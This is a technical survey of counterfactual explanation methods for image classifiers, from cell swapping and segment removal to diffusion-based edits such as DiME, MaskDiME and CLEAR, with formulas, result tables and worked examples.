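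Finding the true minimum takes a lot of computation. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, each bird photograph gives a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so two photographs allow 49 × 49 = 2,401 single swaps and about 2.8 million pairs of swaps. They therefore use a greedy search, which tests each possible swap, keeps the one that makes the target class most probable, and repeats with the remaining cells until the classifier predicts the target class.

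For larger grids even one round of this is slow, so they also offer a continuous relaxation. The entries of $a$ may now be fractions that add up to 1, which lets the search overwrite several cells partially and follow the gradient towards better fractions. It adjusts unrestricted numbers $\alpha_i$ and sets

$$a_i=\frac{e^{\alpha_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j}},$$

which keeps every entry positive and the sum at 1. Each row of $P$ gets the same treatment. A penalty on spread-out fractions pushes the solution back towards one whole swap. On the birds, the relaxation found the same swap as the exhaustive trial in 80% of cases, and it reached on average 92% of the target probability that the exhaustive trial reached.

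The number of swaps needed to change the decision varied between datasets. Omniglot contains handwritten characters, and CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species. The values in the last column come from simple arithmetic.

| Images | Grid | Average swaps | Share of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 4 × 4 | 2.67 | 17% |
| Omniglot, Sanskrit characters | 4 × 4 | 1.46 | 9% |
| CUB, random target species | 7 × 7 | 7.4 | 15% |
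| CUB, similar target species | 7 × 7 | 5.3 | 11% |

The bird illustrations show only the first and strongest swap, such as the auklet's beak. Changing the predicted species took five to seven swaps on average, so each illustration shows only part of the explanation.

The choice of cells seems to depend on the target species. The search picked the same first cell in the original image 78% of the time when Goyal and colleagues changed the donor image but kept the target species, compared with 42% when they changed the target species. The selected cells lay on the bird in 97% of cases, and the researchers later used the highlighted regions to teach people to tell species apart.

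### What a greedy search can miss

Suppose an image has four cells, A to D, each with one possible replacement. There are two classes, so the decision changes once the target class's probability exceeds 0.50. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Number of swaps | Target probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| One | A 0.30, B 0.22, C 0.18, D 0.12 |
| Two | A+B 0.42, A+C 0.38, A+D 0.33, B+C 0.30, B+D 0.26, C+D 0.60 |
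| Three, including A and B | A+B+C 0.55, A+B+D 0.47 |

Greedy search swaps A first, then B, then C, and reports three swaps. But swapping only C and D would have been enough. Each has little effect by itself, which could happen if each contained half of a beak and the classifier responded only to a whole one. Because the search keeps A after choosing it, it never tests C and D as a pair.

If C and D together had reached only 0.40, no pair would have worked and three swaps would have been the minimum. The search would have taken the same steps and given the same answer, so you can't tell from its output whether fewer swaps would have worked. The averages for digits, characters and birds are therefore upper limits on the number of swaps needed.

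### Requiring the same body part

Some of the swaps made little sense. In one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, the search replaced a bird's head with the donor's long legs, and overall the two cells showed the same body part only 20% of the time. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, added a second term to the choice of each swap:

$$\max_{i,j}\;\log p(k\mid Z)+\lambda\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}{\sum_{j'}\exp(u_i\cdot v_{j'}/\tau)}.$$

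Here $u_i$ describes cell $i$ of the original and $v_j$ describes cell $j$ of the donor. The fraction is large when cell $i$ resembles cell $j$ more than the donor's other cells. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.4, and $\tau$, which controls how selective the fraction is, was 0.1. The descriptions come from a separate network trained on unlabeled photographs. With the bird classifier's own descriptions, only 10.1% of swaps matched body parts, compared with 22.0% with the separate network. A network trained to tell one kind of beak from another apparently doesn't describe all beaks similarly.

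They also drew on many donors at once, because in a single photograph the relevant part may be hidden behind a branch or seen from the wrong side. This makes the search more than ten times slower. To speed it up, they computed the similarity of all pairs of cells, which takes little compute, and ran the classifier only on the most similar 10%. The results for CUB with VGG16 show what each change contributed.

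| Version | Same body part | Average swaps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor, no matching (the 2019 method) | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| One donor, matching | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| Many donors, no matching | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| Many donors, matching | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| Many donors, matching, only the top 10% tested | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

Matching alone made the explanations less sparse. The reduction in swaps came from the additional donors, and it did not appear on photographs of dogs, where the full method needed slightly more swaps than the 2019 method (6.6 against 6.3). The tenfold speedup that Vandenhende and colleagues report is relative to the unfiltered search with many donors, and the original search with one donor is still faster. Even the full method matched body parts in only about a third of swaps, though the measure is strict because it represents a whole wing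 by a single point in one cell.

Calling these cells regions is also misleading because, in VGG16, each cell at this depth can draw on a window 212 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The pixels near the centre of the window usually count most, but copying a "beak cell" may also bring along information about the rest of the donor image. The number of swaps also depends on where one cuts the network. When Vandenhende and colleagues moved the cut in ResNet50 to a slightly earlier layer, the average number of swaps fell from 8.0 to 3.2, even though the classifier was the same. It therefore makes little sense to compare these counts between networks or to treat a low count as evidence of a simple decision.

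In *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) narrow the search further because two cells can resemble each other even when both lie outside the animal. They outline the object in both photographs with a segmentation model, discard every cell outside it, and try the original's remaining cells in order of their importance to the current class. If the object covers 20 of the 49 cells in each photograph, the number of possible swaps drops from 2,401 to 400. However, the search can no longer reveal that a classifier relies on the background. The 97% figure for the 2019 method is informative only because that search could also choose the sky or a branch.

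*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025), a second paper by the same three researchers, explains misclassified images. Its method weakens the features around each cell in turn and scores the cell by how far the prediction falls. It replaces the highest-scoring cell with a similar, influential cell from a set of 20 correctly classified images, and repeats until the classifier gives the right answer. The paper calls the score an approximate Shapley value. A Shapley value averages a cell's contribution over all combinations of the other cells, but this approximation uses only one combination, the complete image. If either of two cells is enough to sustain the wrong prediction, weakening one changes little, so both receive low scores.

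### Removing segments

Swapping requires a suitable donor. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, need only the image itself. Their method, SEDC, divides the image into segments, usually patches of similar colour, and looks for a set of segments $E$ such that

$$C(I\setminus E)\neq c\quad\text{and}\quad C(I\setminus E')=c\;\text{ for every smaller set } E' \text{ within } E.$$

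Here $C$ gives the predicted class, $c$ is the original class and $I\setminus E$ is the image without those segments. The second condition makes the set irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of it would change the class. An irreducible set is not always the smallest. In the four-cell example, A, B and C form an irreducible set because no two of them reach 0.50, but C and D are a smaller solution.

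SEDC first removes each segment alone, then takes the set that lowers the original class's score most and tries adding each remaining segment to it. It keeps the earlier sets on a list, so it can return to a smaller set if the larger ones lower the score less. Returning to a smaller set would not help in the four-cell example, where removing A and B together lowers the score most until adding C changes the decision.

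In one test, the method divided a photograph of a chihuahua into 37 segments. It ran the classifier at least 73 times to find that replacing two segments near the nose with the image's average colour changed the prediction to "French bulldog". Vermeire and Martens also checked 100 explanations for photographs of cats. Of these, 96 were irreducible and two were not. The other two, with 16 and 23 segments, had too many subsets to check within 15 seconds.

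Removing the segments ranked most important does not reliably change the class. For each of 100 cat photographs, Vermeire and Martens removed the top segments according to LIME and SHAP, two widely used importance methods, using as many segments as SEDC had needed to change the class. The class changed in only 49% of cases with LIME and 62% with SHAP.

A version of SEDC with a chosen target class can explain a misclassification by finding segments whose removal leads to the correct class. It found such segments for 86% of 2,121 misclassified photographs. The largest groups of failures were photographs of a computer mouse that the classifier had labelled "desk" or "desktop computer". The mouse was a small object among large ones, and in one photograph the classifier still didn't predict "mouse" after everything else was removed. Removing segments can uncover evidence for the target class that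 is already in the picture, but it can't add features the picture lacks, such as spots on a cougar's coat.

### The fill changes the region

Removing part of a photograph means putting something else in its place. Blacking out a segment has little effect if it is already dark. Blurring erases fine detail but leaves large shapes, so Vermeire and Martens suggest blurring where details decide the class and an average colour where outlines do. For the chihuahua, they also tried blurring and random pixels, and the nose remained part of the explanation each time, which is reassuring for that photograph but doesn't show that other explanations would be as stable.

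Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, compared fills more systematically. Their method, FIDO, learns a mask $R$ that equals 1 wherever the fill replaces a pixel. The edited image is

$$x=(1-R)\odot x_0+R\odot\hat x,$$

where $\hat x$ is the fill, ideally from a generative model that takes the rest of the photograph into account. FIDO gives each pixel a probability of replacement, draws masks at random from these probabilities, fills the holes, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. To find the smallest region whose removal hurts the original class $c$, it minimises the average over masks of

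$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}+\lambda\sum_i R_i.$$

The first term falls as the classifier loses confidence in $c$, and the second grows with the number of replaced pixels. The search takes about a minute per image on one graphics processor. To reduce scattered specks, the method learns a coarser mask of 56 by 56 values and penalises differences between neighbouring values. The region's compactness therefore comes partly from the method rather than the classifier.

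Even so, this objective tended to select meaningless patches. Chang and colleagues suspect that, because an ImageNet classifier has 999 other classes, there are too many easy ways to lower its confidence in the correct class, as with adversarial examples. For most experiments they switched to the reverse task of finding the smallest region that preserves the class when the fill replaces everything else. Such a region is sufficient for the decision, but removing it might not change the decision.

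They ran this reverse search on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with the same classifier and six fills. The box error is the share of photographs in which a box around the selected region overlapped too little with the box people had drawn around the object. The compactness score is better when the region is small and the classifier still recognises it after cropping and enlargement. Lower is better for both measures.

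| Fill | Box error | Compactness score |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the training images | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Inpainting, variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Inpainting, generative adversarial network | 57.0% | −0.021 |

Every row used the same classifier and photographs, so the differences come from the fill. When the researchers filled randomly chosen pixels in 1,000 photographs, the classifier's confidence in the right class stayed much higher with the two inpainting networks than with an average colour, blur or noise. This suggests that a crude fill lowers confidence whatever it covers, so a search that uses one partly finds the places where the fill itself lowers confidence most.

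The adversarial network gave the most compact regions but the worst box error, partly because a small region inside a large object overlaps too little with the object's box. Chang and colleagues also think that some of the network's regions capture useful context, such as the net around a fish. They may be right, but when they compare fills, they count marks outside the object's box as artefacts. Without independent knowledge of what the classifier uses, we cannot tell whether a mark outside the box is useful context or an artefact.

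### Images unlike the training data

All these methods face the objection that the edited input resembles nothing in the training set. If no training photograph showed a dog with a grey patch over its nose, training did not determine how the classifier should respond to one. Chang and colleagues call any explanation that depends on such inputs unsatisfactory. SEDC gives the same output whether the label changed from chihuahua to French bulldog because the nose was missing or because the flat patch resembles a French bulldog's flat face.

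A more realistic fill is the obvious remedy, though Chang and colleagues accept that it can only be as good as the generator. If someone removes a bird's beak, a good inpainting model may well paint one back in, because the rest of the bird implies a beak. The classifier's decision then stays the same even if it relies heavily on beaks. The test therefore measures how much information the region adds to what its surroundings already provide. More recent methods use the generator to change the region instead of filling it neutrally. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) selects the smallest region that is crucial to the original class and edits only that region with a diffusion model.

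Swapping is partly defensible because every cell comes from a real photograph. The pasted pictures in the 2019 paper are only illustrations that the classifier never receives, so their visible seams can't affect its decision. But the combination of cells can still be abnormal, since there may be no photograph that would produce an auklet's grid with one cell from a cormorant. Matching body parts makes the combination more plausible but doesn't guarantee that such a photograph exists.

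Another reply is that the edits need not be realistic. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* distinguishes simulating a disease from auditing a classifier, and argues that an auditor needs a small edit that the classifier accepts, even if a doctor would not. The paper also criticises the 2019 swaps because the method does not ensure that the copied cells correspond to the features that caused the donor image's classification.

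One method starts with scans that the classifier labelled diseased. A tool called ReX blanks out different combinations of areas in each scan to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the diagnosis. To explain a scan labelled healthy, the method takes the most similar diseased scan and collects the pixel values in its minimal set. It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards those values step by step, and enlarges the rectangle if no shift changes the decision. On 560 brain images labelled tumour-free, the better of two variants changed the decision in 85% of cases, and its altered images stayed closer to the originals than those from a generative adversarial network or a diffusion model. Pasting in the diseased pixels directly could also change the decision, but it replaced large parts of the image, including entire lesions in photographs of skin.

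The argument that edits need not look realistic is convincing for an audit. If brightening a small rectangle makes the classifier answer "tumour", the classifier has a fault, whatever the rectangle looks like. The argument is less convincing when the aim is to explain why the classifier labelled the unedited scan healthy, since the edit may work through a sensitivity that played no part in that decision. The choice of fill also remains a problem, because ReX typically blanks out areas with zeros, and this influences which pixel values enter the database.

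## How do diffusion methods keep an edit local?

Diffusion models can draw new content, unlike methods that swap or remove regions, and several methods use them to explain ordinary classifiers. But a diffusion model normally redraws the whole photograph, so much of the work since 2022 has gone into limiting the redrawing to the part that matters for the decision.

### Steering a diffusion model with the classifier

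The noisy images from which a diffusion model learns follow a simple formula. The noisy version of an original image $x_0$ at step $t$ is

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ increases. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the noisy image consists of 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. Generation runs through the steps in reverse. At each step the network predicts the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\Sigma$ of a slightly cleaner image, and the next image is a random draw from that distribution. A classifier can steer the process by shifting the mean:

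$$z_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(z_t)-\Sigma(z_t)\nabla L,\;\Sigma(z_t)\big).$$

Subtracting the gradient of the classification loss $L$ makes each draw a little more like the target class.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, built a method called DiME on this principle. Instead of starting from pure noise, DiME adds noise to the original image up to step 60 of 200 and works back from there, so the coarse layout survives. Ordinary classifiers are trained on clean photographs, so their gradients on noisy images are unreliable. At every step, DiME therefore runs the generator all the way to a clean image, computes the gradient of the loss there, and divides it by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ to approximate the gradient for the noisy image. The exact gradient would require storing every intermediate calculation, which takes too much memory.

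Using a clean image greatly raises the flip rate. On a small set of portraits that a classifier sorted into smiling and not smiling, DiME had a flip rate of 97.9%, compared with 19.7% when Jeanneret and colleagues applied the classifier directly to the noisy images and 70.0% when they used the gradient at the original photograph throughout. But producing the clean images takes a lot of computation. The inner run takes 60 steps at first, then 59, and so on, which adds up to 1,830 uses of the network, consistent with the roughly 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report for a single explanation.

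DiME's success also doesn't extend to harder tasks. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lists a flip rate of 0% for DiME on each of three pairs of ImageNet classes, using Sobieski and colleagues' published results.

### Why the whole picture changes

DiME adds noise to every pixel and then repaints them all, including those that have nothing to do with a smile. As a control, Jeanneret and colleagues added noise to the portraits and let the generator repaint them without guidance from the classifier. This changed the classification by accident in 8.6% of cases. The $l_1$ distance from the original in those cases was 0.0492, compared with 0.0430 for DiME, so repainting alone changed the pixels about as much as the full method did. In the finished pictures, pendants and hands often came out in a slightly different shape.

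The result also depends on the random noise. Guo and colleagues ran several methods five times each on the same portraits and measured how much the edited versions differed in appearance. DiME scored 0.2139, while their own method, which confines the edit with masks, scored 0.0395. Jeanneret and colleagues consider such variety an advantage, since a classifier's mistake can have more than one explanation. Guo and colleagues attribute much of it to changes in irrelevant background. The control experiment partly supports their reading, because a good deal of change occurred even without the classifier.

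### A distance penalty and a borrowed gradient

The mildest remedy is to penalise distance from the original. DiME already has two such penalties, one for perceived difference and one for $l_1$ distance, but its designers kept the second small to protect image quality. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, made the $l_1$ distance a main part of the guidance. At each step their method, DVCE, pushes the image in the direction

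$$g=0.1\,c-0.15\,d.$$

Here $c$ is the direction that raises the log-probability of the target class fastest, and $d$ is the direction that increases the $l_1$ distance fastest. Both are scaled to length 1, so the same two weights worked for all the images and classifiers tested, whereas an earlier diffusion method needed new settings for each image. DVCE starts halfway through the noising process, at step 100 of 200.

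DVCE also avoids DiME's long inner run. It estimates the clean image in one go by solving the noising equation for the original:

$$\hat x_t=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon(z_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},$$

where $\hat\epsilon(z_t)$ is the network's estimate of the noise. Most later methods use this denoised estimate or something close to it. It is much cheaper than a complete inner run, but also rougher.

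A penalty discourages change equally across the image but doesn't forbid it anywhere, so the sampler repaints the sky as well as the animal. Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with the earlier sparse method of Boreiko and colleagues on the same robust classifier. DVCE's edits were more realistic but about 2.5 times as far from the original in $l_1$ distance, a trade-off that the next section examines.

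DVCE has a second problem, which concerns whose decision the picture explains. For an ordinary classifier, the guidance produced hardly any visible change and the results resembled adversarial examples, even though the classifier received denoised estimates. Augustin and colleagues therefore brought in a robust classifier to help. Let $v$ be the gradient direction of the ordinary classifier, scaled to length 1. If the robust classifier's gradient is more than 30° away from $v$, DVCE replaces it with a gradient along

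$$u=\cos(30^\circ)\,v+\sin(30^\circ)\,w_\perp\approx 0.87\,v+0.5\,w_\perp,$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of the robust classifier's gradient at right angles to $v$, also scaled to length 1. They call this a cone projection, because all directions within 30° of $v$ form a cone. The idea is that a small step along $u$ still raises the ordinary classifier's confidence in the target class, while the robust classifier contributes recognisable features.

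*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that, over 100 steps for each of 100 images, the two classifiers' gradients were more than 60° apart in 97.73% of cases, so DVCE nearly always uses the mixed direction. The ordinary classifier supplies the longer component of that direction, but its gradient alone produced almost no visible change, which suggests that much of what a viewer notices comes from the robust classifier's component. The paper concludes that the changes can't be attributed to the ordinary classifier alone, and the figures support this. DVCE explains a blend of the two classifiers, whereas Boreiko and colleagues explained a robust classifier in place of the ordinary one.

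### Masks from the difference image

A mask can rule out changes in part of the picture, which a penalty can't. ACE, which Jeanneret and colleagues published in 2023, adds the mask after the search. According to Guo and colleagues, it works in two stages. It first runs an adversarial search, using a diffusion model to keep the changes meaningful, and produces a draft that may differ from the original anywhere. It then compares the draft with the original pixel by pixel, marks the areas with large differences as the mask, and repaints the picture so that only those areas change.

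For the repainting, ACE uses RePaint, a procedure that turns an ordinary diffusion model into an inpainting tool without retraining it. At every step, RePaint combines two noisy images:

$$z_{t-1}=M\odot z^{\text{gen}}_{t-1}+(1-M)\odot z^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}.$$

At each step, the generator fills in the area inside the mask $M$, while the area outside is the original photograph with that step's level of noise added. The two parts may not match at first, because the generator produced its part before it had the latest version of the surroundings. To make them match, RePaint adds noise to the combined image again and repeats the step, by default 20 times according to Sobieski and colleagues. At the end the noise level is zero, so the pixels outside the mask are those of the original.

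The weakness of this approach is the choice of mask. A difference image shows where the search changed the picture, but a large change didn't necessarily affect the decision. If many small changes outside the mask helped to change the decision, restoring the original pixels there may change it back. In the figures that Sobieski and colleagues collected, the version of ACE with an $l_1$ penalty had a flip rate of only 47% between zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses). Those figures don't show how much of the shortfall came from the restoration.

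FastDiME, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2024 for experiments on spurious features, applies the mask during sampling. It replaces DiME's inner run with the one-step denoised estimate and computes the mask from pixel differences between that estimate and the original. Applying the mask earlier should keep irrelevant changes from building up. But DiME's control experiment showed that the sampler changes pixels everywhere for reasons unrelated to the classifier, so pixel differences are a poor guide to which regions matter to the classifier. Guo and colleagues mapped the size of the updates at each step and found that, with a difference mask, the updates were scattered across the portrait almost as if there were no mask.

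### A mask that follows the gradient

Guo and colleagues' MaskDiME takes its mask from the classifier's gradient. It computes how strongly the classification loss responds to each pixel of the current clean image, averages the absolute values over the three colour channels, and keeps the pixels with the strongest response. It then combines generated and original content by the same rule as RePaint. MaskDiME computes a new mask at every step, so the editable area can grow or move with the mouth as a smile develops.

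Guo and colleagues' method uses two masks of different sizes. The larger one limits changes to the noisy image and covers the top 5% of pixels for the smile task and the top 10% for other tasks. The smaller one lies inside it and limits changes to the clean image that the classifier receives. On a portrait of 128 by 128 pixels, the top 5% is about 819 pixels, and the smaller mask keeps half of them. The method then widens both masks slightly to close gaps. Guo and colleagues added the smaller mask because, with a single mask, the classifier's gradient weakened as the portrait approached the target class, and the penalties for differing from the original outweighed it.

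Their tests on smiles separate the effect of the mask from that of the one-step estimate. Replacing DiME's inner run with the estimate cut the flip rate from 97.2% to 55.2%. Making the guidance eight times stronger raised the flip rate to 100%, but changed an average of 5.71 facial attributes per portrait. A fixed mask reduced that average to 2.98, and the complete method reduced it to 2.78. Most of this reduction therefore comes from having a mask at all. The adaptive masks improved realism more than they reduced the number of changed attributes.

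Guo and colleagues generated 1,000 edited portraits with each method on the same graphics processor. MaskDiME was more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME. Some of the speedup over DiME comes from MaskDiME's stronger guidance, because DiME starts again with a higher guidance weight whenever an edit fails.

The finished picture is identical to the original outside the last mask. The mask's size depends on a percentage that the researchers set by hand for each task. Jeanneret and colleagues had noticed that the gradients for "smile" are concentrated in one part of the face, while those for "young" are spread over all of it. A method that always keeps the top 10% will return a compact edit in both cases. The size of the edited area therefore depends partly on the chosen percentage and is not a measurement of how localised the classifier's evidence is.

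Guo and colleagues warn that the gradient-based mask may miss the relevant part of the image when there are many classes, as in ImageNet, because the gradients are then noisy and spatially inconsistent. They suggest that a separate tool for locating the region might help, but it would require more computation.

### Fixing the region before the search

Sobieski and colleagues settle the region $R$ before the edit begins and, as described earlier, allow no changes outside it. The task is to draw a sample $x$ from

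$$p\big(x\;\big|\;\text{the classifier predicts } k,\;\;(1-R)\odot x=(1-R)\odot x_0\big),$$

where $k$ is the target class. This is inpainting with an additional demand on what the new content must achieve.

An ordinary diffusion model starts from an image that is noisy all over, so the classifier has little information to use. Sobieski and colleagues use a bridge model, a generator that learns from damaged photographs paired with their intact originals. For inpainting, the damaged photograph has a hole filled with noise and is clean everywhere else, so the classifier can use the surroundings from the beginning.

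1. Fill the region with random noise $\epsilon$ and leave the rest alone: $x_1=(1-R)\odot x_0+R\odot\epsilon$.
2. Move part of the way back to the original: $x_\tau=(1-\tau)\,x_0+\tau\,x_1$. With $\tau=0.6$, the content of the region is 40% original and 60% noise. Outside the region the two images are the same, so mixing them changes nothing.
3. Let the bridge model predict the finished image $\hat x$ from the current image $x_n$. This is the denoised estimate, and the classifier receives it in place of $x_n$.
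4. Compute the gradient of $\log p(k\mid\hat x)$ with respect to $x_n$.
5. Smooth this gradient over successive steps to get $\bar g_n$, divide it by the length $G$ of the first smoothed gradient, and add it to the current image with weight $s$: $\bar x_n=x_n+s\,\bar g_n/G$.
6. Mix the result with the predicted image, $x_{n-1}=m\,\hat x+(1-m)\,\bar x_n$, and return to step 3. The weight $m$ rises to 1 by the last step.

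Because the classifier's contribution is part of $\bar x_n$, the mixing in step 6 also gives the classifier the most influence at the start and none at the end. The standard formula would have given it the most influence over the last steps. Sobieski and colleagues found that their version produced more meaningful edits, and they point out that a strong classifier signal near the end makes adversarial changes more likely.

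They added these devices one at a time and showed the effect on a photograph of a zebra. The goal was to make a ResNet50 classify it as a sorrel, and the region to edit was the whole animal. Applying the classifier to the noisy content filled the region unrealistically. Using the denoised estimate produced a horse shape with parts missing. Smoothing filled in the missing parts, and dividing by the length of the first gradient removed artefacts and improved the colours. Step 2, which they call trajectory truncation, made the edit subtler because the generator no longer had to invent the animal's outline from nothing. On about 2,000 images, each addition improved realism.

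The smoothing uses Adam, an optimiser normally used to train networks. For each colour value, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the gradient's typical size. At the first step, both come from the same single gradient, so every colour value with a non-zero gradient moves by practically the same amount, however sensitive the classifier is to it. The $l_{1.5}$ distance does nearly the reverse, concentrating change on the most influential pixels. Nothing in the method favours changing few pixels within the region, so any sparsity comes from confining the edit to that region.

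The region can come from three sources. The automatic option starts with an attribution map from integrated gradients, a method that adds up the classifier's gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Keeping only the highest-scoring pixels gave scattered specks, so Sobieski and colleagues divide the image into square cells, add up the absolute scores in each cell, and keep the cells with the highest totals until they cover a chosen share of the image. Suppose one cell of 4 by 4 pixels has a single pixel scoring 2 and the rest scoring 0, while all 16 pixels in another cell score 0.3. Ranking individual pixels would favour the first cell, but the second ranks higher by total, with 4.8 against 2. For a photograph of a squirrel, with cells of 16 by 16 pixels and a limit of 5% of the image, the selected cells covered the head.

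The cell size, the area and the attribution method are again settings. Sobieski and colleagues tried 11 attribution methods on images of zebras and sorrels, with flip rates from 86.0% to 98.4%. Integrated gradients had a flip rate of 97.4% and offered the best balance across all their measures.

A segmentation model can also supply the region. The user types "zebra" or "cat" and gets an outline of the animal, which doesn't depend on what the classifier responds to. Sobieski and colleagues discarded outlines that covered more than 40% of the image, because the bridge model was trained on holes of 20% to 30% and performed poorly on much larger ones. Limiting the edit to an outline also protects parts of the image that the generator draws badly. In a photograph of someone holding a night snake, limiting the edit to the snake prevented the generator from spoiling the hand.

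Finally, users can paint the region themselves. In one example, editing only the paws switched the classifier from "cat" to "tiger", and so did editing only the snout. To test hand-drawn regions at scale, Sobieski and colleagues paired photographs at random with irregular masks that covered 10% to 20% of the image. The edits still changed the classifier's decision in 87.6% to 96.9% of cases, depending on the pair of classes. The method can therefore change the decision from almost anywhere in the picture, which affects how much one can learn about the classifier from a successful edit.

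With this method, unlike with MaskDiME, the user knows before seeing the result which pixels may change. Sobieski and colleagues state that the bridge model leaves everything outside the region unchanged, but their published pseudocode doesn't quite enforce this. The gradient in step 5 covers the whole image, and because $m$ equals 1 at the last step, the final image is entirely the model's prediction. Pixels outside the region therefore stay the same only to the extent that the model reproduces them. Copying the original pixels back at the end would take one more line of code, and anyone who needs an exact guarantee would need to check that the software does this.

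The bridge model also uses the generator only 100 times per explanation, compared with 520 for ACE and 2,410 for a version in which Sobieski and colleagues replaced the bridge with RePaint. However, MaskDiME needs only about a tenth as much graphics memory.

### Smaller images and a fixed noise level

Two more methods from 2026 keep the adaptive mask and make generation faster. Both come from the Technical University of Denmark team that developed MaskDiME, and the team measured the reported speeds itself.

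*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits a compressed version of the photograph. An encoder turns the photograph into a much smaller grid of numbers, the generator edits the grid, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. This saves a lot of computation, but the encoder and decoder don't reproduce a photograph exactly, so details can change all over the picture even if the edit touches only the mouth. An earlier method, ECED, dealt with this by adjusting the decoder for each photograph, which uses up part of the time saved.

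CLEAR uses a simpler remedy. At each of its 20 steps, it computes a heat map with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to find the areas that count towards a class. It keeps the areas with the highest scores for the target class, reduces them to the largest connected patch and widens the patch a little. The classifier's guidance applies only inside this mask. After decoding, CLEAR replaces everything outside the last mask with the original pixels:

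$$x=M\odot x_{\text{decoded}}+(1-M)\odot x_0.$$

The guarantee is exact regardless of how well the decoder works. It also doesn't weaken the check on the classifier's decision, because the classifier receives the same kind of combined image throughout the process. The first mask is the least reliable part, because it is based on evidence for the target class in the original photograph, which may contain very little such evidence. The mask covers the top 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet, and these values are also hand-picked.

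The other change in CLEAR concerns guidance that works against the generator. The generator in CLEAR predicts a velocity $v$, the direction in which the compressed image should move to become a natural picture. The classifier pushes in a direction $u$. If the two conflict, following $u$ completely can lead to excessive editing, while removing the conflicting part can leave the edit too weak. CLEAR splits $u$ into a part along $v$ and a part at right angles to it. It keeps the second part and reduces the first by the fraction

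$$\beta=\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5}\Big)$$

whenever the cosine is negative. Take a push of length 1 whose cosine with $v$ is −0.3. The fraction is 0.6, so the opposing part shrinks from 0.3 to 0.12. At a cosine of −0.5 or below, it disappears. This doesn't confine the edit to a place, but it should reduce the overediting that a mask can't prevent inside its own borders.

On 1,000 portraits of 256 by 256 pixels, CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58.1 times as fast as DiME.

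*FiRe* addresses a different problem with DiME and its successors, which work backwards from high noise to low. When there is a lot of noise, the generator can make large changes but can't easily keep them in one place. As the noise falls, the changes stay local but may be too small to alter the decision. FiRe instead adds a moderate amount of noise once and repeatedly improves the noisy image at that level. To get a clean image for the classifier, it uses a generator that predicts one in a single step and is meant to be more accurate than the one-step estimates in FastDiME and MaskDiME.

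Because all the changes build up in the same noisy image, FiRe needs a different kind of mask from MaskDiME's. MaskDiME's mask can move, and when an area drops out of it, the original content returns there and the unfinished edit is lost. FiRe adds each new mask to all the previous ones, so the editable area of the noisy image can only grow. A separate mask with soft edges, based only on the current gradient, controls what appears in the clean picture. Outside the soft mask, the picture is identical to the original, and along its edge the new content fades into the old, which avoids the visible seams that a hard border can produce. The two masks may cover different areas, so the noisy image can contain changes that no longer show in the picture but might still influence what the model generates in the visible part.

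FiRe also stops as soon as the target class reaches a set probability. Before that, it adjusts the strength of the guidance at step $k$ of at most $K$ to

$$\eta_k=\eta\cdot\frac{k}{K-1}\cdot\frac{P-p}{P},$$

where $\eta$ is the basic strength, $p$ is the current probability of the target class and $P$ is the stopping threshold. The first step is an exception and uses 30% of the basic strength. If the threshold were 80% and the probability had reached 40%, the last factor would halve the guidance. Stopping early avoids changes that the decision no longer requires. There is a cost, as Jeanneret and colleagues found when they tried it with DiME. The flip rate hardly changed, but the average probability of the target class fell from about 92% to 65%.

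FiRe took 6.37 minutes for 1,000 portraits of 128 by 128 pixels, or about 0.4 seconds each. It was about three times as fast as MaskDiME and used one eighth of the arithmetic operations. The two speed-ups don't show whether FiRe is faster than CLEAR, because the tests used portraits of different sizes.

The table shows where each method's region comes from and what happens outside it.

| Method | What or who chooses the region | When the mask applies | Are pixels outside it guaranteed unchanged? |
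|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | No region | Never | No |
| DVCE | No region, only a distance penalty | Never | No |
| ACE | Difference image | After the search, while RePaint repaints the picture | Yes, outside the mask |
| FastDiME | Difference image | During sampling | Doubtful: with this kind of mask, updates stayed scattered across the picture |
| MaskDiME | Classifier gradient | At every step, with new masks each time | Yes, outside the last mask |
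| Region-constrained counterfactuals | Attribution scores added up over cells, a segmenter or the user | From the start, with a fixed mask | Required by definition, but the pseudocode doesn't copy the original pixels back |
| CLEAR | Classifier gradient, through Grad-CAM | At every step, and again on the decoded picture | Yes, outside the last mask |
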